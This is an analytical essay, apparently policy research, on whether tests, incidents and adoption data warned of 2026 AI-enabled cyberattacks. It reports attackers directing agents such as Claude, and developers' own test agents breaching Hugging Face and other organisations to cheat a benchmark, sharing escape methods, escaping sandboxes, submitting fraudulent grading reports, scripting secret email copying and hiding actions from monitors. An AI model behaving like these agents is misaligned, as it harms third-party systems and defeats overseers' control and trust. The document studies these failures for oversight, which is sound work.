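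Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. In one example from Anthropic, the agent worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its claims.

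Outsiders doubted parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published nothing that would let others verify the attack or defend against it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but pointed out that nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. Both comments appear in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared technical evidence privately.

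Others had stronger doubts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found the 90% figure hard to believe but still thought such tools made espionage easier. The day after publication, Anthropic also had to correct its post, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the true rate was often several per second.

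If people supply only 10 to 20% of the effort, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets, but if they supply half, it can attack only twice as many. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have needed about ten people, which fits the high end of the five-to-tenfold range, but this is also Anthropic's estimate, not an independent check. He also said that people had built the system that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. The doubters may well be right that Anthropic overstated the agent's independence, but none of them gave good reason to think that the break-ins hadn't happened.

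### Later attacks

Criminals with fewer resources soon used agents in similar ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of access credentials belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker with one stolen credential gained full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that two Chinese undergraduates used agents to find more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in a month.

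These are the cases Anthropic considered most notable, and it sees only attacks that use its own models. Google reported a near miss on 11 May 2026, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company had high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day in a popular administration tool. They planned to use the exploit widely, but their own errors probably got in the way, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company's discovery may have prevented the attack.

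By the autumn, attacks seemed to need even less human work. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites*, which draws on Reuters, describes a campaign that began on 25 September. Its operator gave agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters each. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who documented it, estimates that the operator spent about $5,000 on AI, or roughly $50 per successful breach. That implies about 100 successes in 1,200 attempts, a rate of about 8%, which could still be profitable for an attacker. Reuters could not establish whether the agents had stolen data, and Deere, one of the targets, found no evidence that they had reached sensitive information.

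On 16 November Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system worked from flaws that software makers had just fixed, and that its targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, reports that the evidence came from an exposed server. Such a server provides good evidence of what attackers built, but much weaker evidence of how much damage they did.

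Government agencies have also begun to confirm cases. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using an agent-based attack tool since at least August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These figures may overstate the success rate, because victims are much more likely to investigate a successful attack than a failed one.

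Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If the underlying rate were still 11 and the cases were independent, the chance of 22 or more in a month would be about 0.2%. The count is useful to watch, but it can't show how much of the rise is due to agents, because it includes flaws that people found without AI and can also rise when investigators look harder.

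### The lead times

The table lists the tests, company decisions and attacks in chronological order. Day 0 is 15 September 2025, the approximate date Anthropic detected GTG-1002.

| Day | Date | Tests and company decisions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mid-September 2025 | | Anthropic detects GTG-1002 |
| 59 | 13 November 2025 | | Anthropic discloses GTG-1002 |
| 143 | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI launches its first High model | |
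| 204 | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which finishes AISI's range that month | |
| 238 | 11 May 2026 | | Google reports a zero-day exploit built with AI |
| 326 | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | |
| 351 | 1 September 2026 | OpenAI declares Astra Critical | |
| 375 | 25 September 2026 | | The campaign against 1,200 websites begins |
| 427 | 16 November 2026 | | Google reports an attack with no human involvement |

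OpenAI's first High launch came 143 days after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a lead time of about minus five months. The true lead time was even more negative, because the group was active before Anthropic detected it. AISI's range, a simulated company network, had a lead time of about minus seven months, because no model could take it over alone until after spies had used agents to break into real company networks.

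This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the attackers used Claude, another company's model, which OpenAI's threshold didn't cover. But the dates show that agents were already useful to serious attackers months before OpenAI considered any of its own models High. Anthropic had also reported from its tests that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, but it was still selling Claude Code to the public.

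Earlier incidents gave some warning of later ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, weeks before the company detected GTG-1002. The GTG-1002 disclosure came 368 days before Google reported an attack without human involvement, though the real lead time was shorter because that attack began before Google reported it. Anthropic responded sensibly to GTG-1002 by expanding its detection systems and improving its filters. But the next cases in its records date from December, so the disclosure gave at best a few weeks' notice of attackers who copied the method.

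### Why the thresholds came late

Company thresholds for cyber danger mostly concern what a model can do by itself, but a skilled attacker needs much less from it. Suppose a break-in has five stages and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each. Alone, it completes all five 33% of the time. If a person checks each stage and lets the agent retry once after a failure, its chance at each stage rises to 96% and its overall chance to 82%, assuming the second try is independent of the first. GTG-1002 succeeded far less often, but its operators checked the agent's work at several points, and their few minutes of work made an unreliable agent useful.

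Critical also requires a model to do something new or to beat strong defences, and most attackers don't need either. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available security tools. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers no longer stand out by technical skill but by how they coordinate agents. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, said in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that attackers still get in through years-old flaws, then use AI to move faster. A test of how well a model finds unknown flaws won't detect this danger.

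Test ranges have the opposite weakness. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the newer Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. With a 2% chance, it would fall to about 31%.

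Testing without defenders should, if anything, lead to warnings that come too early. In practice it can also delay action, because a result that may not apply to defended systems is weak grounds for a burdensome measure. But the lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for the many small organisations with hardly any security staff. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would help to separate the risk to defended systems from the risk to poorly defended ones.

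Companies could also set their thresholds lower, but that would increase false alarms. Much of what GTG-1002 asked of Claude looked like routine security testing, so a rule strict enough to stop the group would also have stopped many professional network defenders. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or block legitimate work. A better test for this danger would resemble the laboratory trial of novices. Researchers would give experienced hackers a defended practice network, let half of them use an agent, and compare how many targets each group breached per day. This trial would measure the kind of help GTG-1002 got, and it could have been run in 2025.

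### Restricting access before the attacks

The strongest case for acting on a test result is Astra. OpenAI restricted its advanced cyber functions because of what the model did in evaluations, before anyone outside the company had used it for harm. None of the attacks described above clearly meets the definition of Critical. Google's fully automated system relied on flaws that software makers had already found and fixed. The campaign against 1,200 websites comes closer. Its agents spent an average of about 23 hours on each successful breach, according to Albeu, and when one large company's public application seemed to have no flaws, they kept searching and found one elsewhere. But the targets were e-commerce websites, and there is little public evidence that many of them were well protected. If that campaign counts as Critical, the lead time was 49 days from OpenAI's announcement on 7 August.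 Otherwise, the lead time is still growing. The lack of a clear case may mean that the restrictions work, or that the danger was never as close as it seemed from the tests.

The measure also had fairly small downsides and was fairly easy to reverse, since OpenAI could widen access later. It is less clear how well it holds up. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and monitors suspicious accounts.

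Anthropic had similarly delayed the wider rollout of Mythos in April because it feared misuse, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes how the company meanwhile worked with other AI developers and companies in a cybersecurity testing alliance called Project Glasswing. Thirty-four days after the announcement, Google reported a zero-day exploit built with AI. The lead time was at most that long, because criminals had built the exploit before Google wrote about it, and possibly before April.

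Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models up to August 2026, which is consistent with the restrictions having worked. But holding back one model couldn't prevent attacks with others, and the criminals Google caught in May hadn't used it. By then, GPT-5.5 had also matched the first Mythos Preview's score on AISI's range. The delay still gave defenders a few weeks to find and fix flaws with a better tool than most attackers had, and AISI reports that defenders using recent models have made significant advances in finding flaws.

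## The 2026 breaches by developers' own agents

Unlike those attacks, other breaches in 2026 involved no person who wanted to break in. AI developers were training or testing agents on their own computers, and the agents broke into other organisations' systems while trying to complete their tasks.

Adoption figures could not have provided warning of these breaches. In the best-known case, the model that did most of the attacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The developers had also switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure the most their models could do. That left tests and earlier incidents as possible triggers for action, and OpenAI had warnings from both.

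### The warnings before Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI flagged the suspicious activity that led it to the attack. Staff traced the intrusion to the company's own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

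METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents using a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers. OpenAI's version of that program didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack didn't affect the agents' scores.

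OpenAI had several warnings before 11 July. The table draws on the company's summary and the longer technical report it published the same day.

| Date | Warning | Days before the attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | 46 | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know what it meant |
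| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff linked it to ExploitGym | 14 | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert led staff to find that an internal service had fallen under outside control | 6 | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

These small incidents came before a larger one, as an incident-based trigger requires, but OpenAI had no agreed response to them. Suppose that stopping a test run for a few days wastes $100,000 if the alarm is false, and that a breach costs the developer and its victim $5 million. If stopping prevents nearly all of that cost and acting afterwards prevents almost none, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is above about 2%. By 27 June staff knew that agents under test were communicating in a way nobody had planned, and it is hard to believe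 the chance of serious trouble was lower than that. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A test had also given a warning. In June, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the attack, often cheated. But OpenAI's cyber thresholds measured what a model could do, not how readily it broke rules, so the finding had no consequence under them. Similar evidence had been building up elsewhere. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use.

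OpenAI acted on such evidence when it paused an internal deployment while it built new safeguards against misbehaving agents, but it didn't apply the same caution to its cyber tests. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company in his newsletter for the pause and for describing the episode in detail.

### How long the news took

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI and other developers to look for earlier cases. In the next table, a range of days covers every possible date in the month of the breach or report.

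| Breach | When it happened | When the tester knew | When others learned | Delay in days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | By 18 September | 18 September | 110 to 140 |
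| OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, a service for sharing code | May | By September | September | 93 to 152 |
| OpenAI's agents at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September (the government), by 25 September (the public) | 84 and at most 99 |
| UK AISI's test agents | 25 to 28 July | By early August | Early August | About 7 |

Four of the six disclosures were delayed by about three months or longer. The other two were quick. OpenAI disclosed an attack that the victim had already announced. AISI disclosed within about a week, even though it was a government body admitting that its agents had broken into GitHub, the largest host of software code.

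Other data suggest that long delays are common. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, lists 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject. Its list also leaves out cases that nobody has disclosed, so the typical delay is probably longer.

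Part of the delay comes from developers not looking for incidents. In mid-October OpenAI added four cases from June to its disclosure page, bringing the total to 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. Better monitoring would shorten such delays.

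A developer may also know of a breach and decide not to disclose it. In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only afterwards, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained that it had always treated misalignment largely as a research question to discuss in publications, whereas the Hugging Face breach had gone through its security process because it harmed the security of two companies. Similar behaviour could thus count as an incident or as a research finding depending on which team received it, and a trigger that depends on incidents fails if the company can classify them as something else.

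OpenAI admitted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that its disclosure practices needed to expand. On 16 September it published a framework in which it promised to lean towards openness even when it was unsure how much an event mattered. It has since disclosed incidents faster, reporting an escape of 20 September within about six days and an incident of 6 October within ten. These are only two cases, and journalists and several attorneys general were watching closely at the time.

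The delays left other people less time to prepare. If OpenAI had treated what its team saw in late May as a reason to review all its agents' internet use, the review could have started 23 days before the breach of the Medicare portal and 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. A prompt public account would have come too late for Anthropic's first breach in April, but it could have led Anthropic and Google to check their own tests in June, which could have spared their victims another two or three months of waiting.

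Prompt disclosure isn't enough if other testers don't act on it. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what could happen in such a test, AISI started the runs that breached GitHub. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that AISI would have avoided its incident if it had changed its methods immediately. AISI changed them after its own breach, and now promises to monitor every test in real time and to have a way of stopping the agent.

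### What the breaches set off

Incidents led the companies responsible to interrupt some of their own work. After OpenAI's two-week pause that summer, Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The second pause at OpenAI followed an escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training run only two and a half hours after the escape, according to *AI*, a round-up of press reports (Parekh, 2026). Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them, but the staff response had not kept up. OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false, so if it covered this run, they should have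 stopped it within about 45 minutes of the escape.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it cut off internet access and set teams of its own agents to attack its defences, then repaired the flaws they found. The public learned of the pause about five or six days after it started and of the restart 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

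A few days into the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A test result therefore held the model back, but the test was for behaviour that the incidents had already made notorious. By early December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described similar tests for GPT-6.2, including whether an agent attacks infrastructure outside its authorised task. It explains that when researchers find a way a model fails, they often build a fixed test for it and run it on later models. An incident can therefore lead to earlier warning about the next model, provided that model fails in a similar way.

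The pauses were short. OpenAI's two add up to about 25 days, while the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November, which Amodei did not link to any incident, will last at least six weeks. The first pause didn't prevent the September escape. The companies decided for themselves when they had done enough to restart.

### Poor precautions or misaligned agents

Martin blames the breaches on the way people ran the tests. In the three cases known when he wrote, in early August, nobody was fully watching the agents as they worked, and it isn't clear that anyone could have stopped them. He considers this easy to fix. He also argues that the conditions were highly artificial and the harm negligible, and he complains that the breaches drew far more attention than a suspected Iranian attack on water supplies in Minnesota, which had nothing to do with AI.

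According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails in the company's products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. So the breach is poor evidence that a customer's agent will do the same. It is much better evidence of what an attacker could do with a similar model and no guardrails, because the agents succeeded against a real company. AISI's tests on simulated networks, which had no active defenders, had left open whether agents could do that.

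Martin's verdict on harm has held up less well. An Anthropic model deleted records at a real business, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. OpenAI's agents caused a shutdown at RubyGems and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public hosting sites. These harms are real, though still small compared with those of an ordinary criminal data breach.

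The argument that agents misbehave only because of artificial test conditions has also weakened. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes agents misbehaving in ordinary use in late November. Meta's Muse agent read an employee's private messages, which Meta called an isolated incident. At a security company, two of xAI's agents made 31 failed attempts in five days to get into applications on employees' accounts, although an owner had told one of them four times not to act on its own.

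Other researchers put more weight on what the agents were trying to do. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the breaches as significant losses of control, and Christiano sees them as the early stages of a takeover.

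Carelessness about security does not fully explain the agents' misbehaviour, because closing the gaps would not have stopped two of them from trying to misbehave. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training meant to make models resist manipulation caused this, but it is uncertain.

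The agents' written reasoning is further evidence of this. One model that took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website questioned several times whether its actions were ethical, but continued. OpenAI also found that, during a training run that contributed to the July prototype, the model probed the limits of its environment more often over time, and training rewarded some of these attempts. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks this is probably how the habit arose. If a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the model for it, and the model cheats more often.

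The design of the test made this worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed honestly rarely gave up, and turned to stranger and riskier methods. A developer can reduce this risk with little effort by letting agents report that a task is impossible and rewarding them when they are right.

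The most plausible account is that training made some agents willing to break rules and weak precautions let them do so outside the company. Kapoor and Narayanan's revised view is similar, although they treat the breaches mainly as a security problem.

The breach also showed that agents can share ways past their limits, a risk that ordinary tests tend to miss. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out. If the agents are separate, about six will succeed, and a test that looks at agents one at a time will record a rare failure. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%, and if the first to succeed can tell the others, all 1,200 may get out. The real rate is unknown, but in the July attack agents did pass on what they found, and some worked on problems unrelated to their own task. A threshold based on how often a single agent fails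 would have been badly misleading.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, is more hopeful. It compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Because the worm was an accident, experts could study it openly and prepare for deliberate attacks. About five weeks later, the US had announced a national response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper argues that an accident is useful when it does little damage and is well understood, and that the right response is to build the capacity to deal with the next one instead of banning whole categories of experiment.

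The history also shows that a trigger achieves little by itself. The response team began with four part-time workers, and a working international network took more than 15 years to build. The essay accepts that there isn't that much time now. It borrows the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems will fail however well people run them. Perrow drew a harsher lesson, that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. Others can also learn from an accident only if those responsible publish enough about it. Hugging Face had first gone to the FBI without knowing who had attacked it.

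### Evidence that only the companies hold

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had written on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. In September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she turned to what others could learn from it. She starts from the claim that no company can durably reduce the risk of losing control of AI on its own. Doing so will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. People can't agree on standards without a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. The companies' public claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

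Cotra concludes that investigators should produce much more concrete evidence, and publish as much of it as possible, before turning to the outside "verification" that others propose. She gives three reasons. Competitors learn about one another's methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from speed, can take part only if they can see the evidence. Readers can judge whether an evaluator is competent, or too friendly to the company, only if its report shows how it reached its conclusions.

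The numbers from 2026 support her point. In its complaint of 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than the company had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No one outside the company knows how many test runs produced those cases. Eighty cases would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 runs, but 0.0008% in ten million. A regulator writing a standard for acceptable testing would need to know the rate and whether it is falling. Axios, as Parekh quotes it, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, but that is not a count of the same kind of event as the 80 in the complaint.

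Public tallies can't replace the companies' data. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. That is about 339 incidents against 315, if the March figure also covers 30 days. Even if incidents were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time, and the publicity after the Hugging Face incident would have made people report more of them. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether agents were becoming more dangerous.

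There are good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full account of a breach can help the next attacker, and Cotra accepts that companies will need to remove trade secrets. Her team had only six days at OpenAI and did not publish the instructions it gave to the models that helped with the analysis. METR has since asked for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A trigger for action would need evidence sooner, so an early report would have to give the basic facts and leave causes for later.

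Openness can hurt the company that practises it. California's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a rival's lawyers might reasonably advise publishing less. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to its technical report and the independent one. But the state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes a passage of the complaint alleging that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the suit penalises secrecy as much as candour, which reduces the disincentive to publish. A law requiring every developer to report the same facts would reduce it further.

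On the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), who will work with its internal data. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is more access than any outsider had before the breaches, but it does not fully meet Cotra's standard, because readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, though Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.

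## Adoption figures as a measure of exposure

Adoption figures are easier to get than the evidence AI companies hold, because many come from surveys and public records. The better they measure exposure, the more useful they are as a trigger for action. The best-known figures count users but don't show what permissions agents have or how closely people supervise them, and they often include chatbots along with agents.

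### Firms that say they use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% at first said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any business function" instead, and the share rose to about 18%. It stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

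If a law had required new safeguards once 15% of firms used AI, the new wording would have triggered them without any change in what firms were doing. The new question includes simple tasks such as drafting emails, which the old one left out, so it gives a better count of AI users but is probably a worse guide to the risks of agents.

Adoption figures also depend on whom researchers ask and how they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but these firms employed 32% of workers. On average, firms that use AI are therefore about twice as large as firms that don't. The 32% is more useful for measuring exposure, because a failure at a hospital chain affects more people than a failure at a corner shop. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used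 generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

The Census survey gives some warning of adoption itself, because the Bureau also asks firms about their plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it by the end of June. Last winter, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by early May 19.8% were. A regulator could use these plans to prepare, but they don't show whether a firm wants a chatbot for writing advertisements or an agent that pays invoices.

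### Firms that put agents to work

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June and asked specifically about agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

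If the sample is representative, the rise is too large to be chance, since random error with 595 respondents from large organisations is about four percentage points either way. But respondents were describing their own employers, and they may not all mean the same thing by "scaling". The pattern is more believable because the Census Bureau also found growth among firms with at least 20 employees and no significant change among smaller ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the Bureau's October release that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees now use AI of some kind, up from 37% in the spring.

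A yearly survey can easily miss a sudden change. Meta released its Muse agents in September, and they quickly reached over four million users (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). By then, McKinsey had already published its 2026 survey results.

### What agents' tools allow

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied agents' tools for the UK's AI Security Institute to find out what agents can do to other people's systems. Many developers publish these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein collected 177,436 MCP tools from public websites, covering November 2024 to February 2026, and used a language model to sort them into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human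 experts agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The share for general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. A firm can fairly easily judge the risk of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but a browser tool is harder to judge because it could download either a needed file or malware.

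The number of tool packages that can make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold in the same period, so the alarming trend is the overall growth, which payment tools roughly matched.

Tool counts can also provide early warning. An unofficial tool for using Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT. But downloads count installations, so the data may mostly reflect developers trying things out. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages had download figures. On one of the two download sites, 13 packages accounted for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a few packages could change the results. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents start building their own tools as they need them. The share of new packages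 showing signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

### How much people let agents do

Tool downloads can't show whether anyone is watching the agent. The best public source on that is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which examined sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that its customers had built.

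In Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, exposure can rise quickly without a new model as users stop checking, and a capability test before release would not detect this.

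Some users stop approving actions as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users are changing how they supervise, and it advises governments against requiring human approval for every action. The company sells agents, so it benefits from this conclusion. It also admits that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Even so, a regulator who counted only approvals could wrongly conclude that an attentive user was not supervising the agent.

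Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But agents make many calls, and if each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would take at least one irreversible action 55% of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones.

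| Source | What it counts | Covers permissions? | Covers supervision? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Firms that use any AI | No | No | Every two weeks |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations scaling agents | No | No | Yearly |
| Stein | Downloads of agent tools | Yes | No | One study, with data to February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Actions of one company's agents | Partly | Roughly | Occasional studies |

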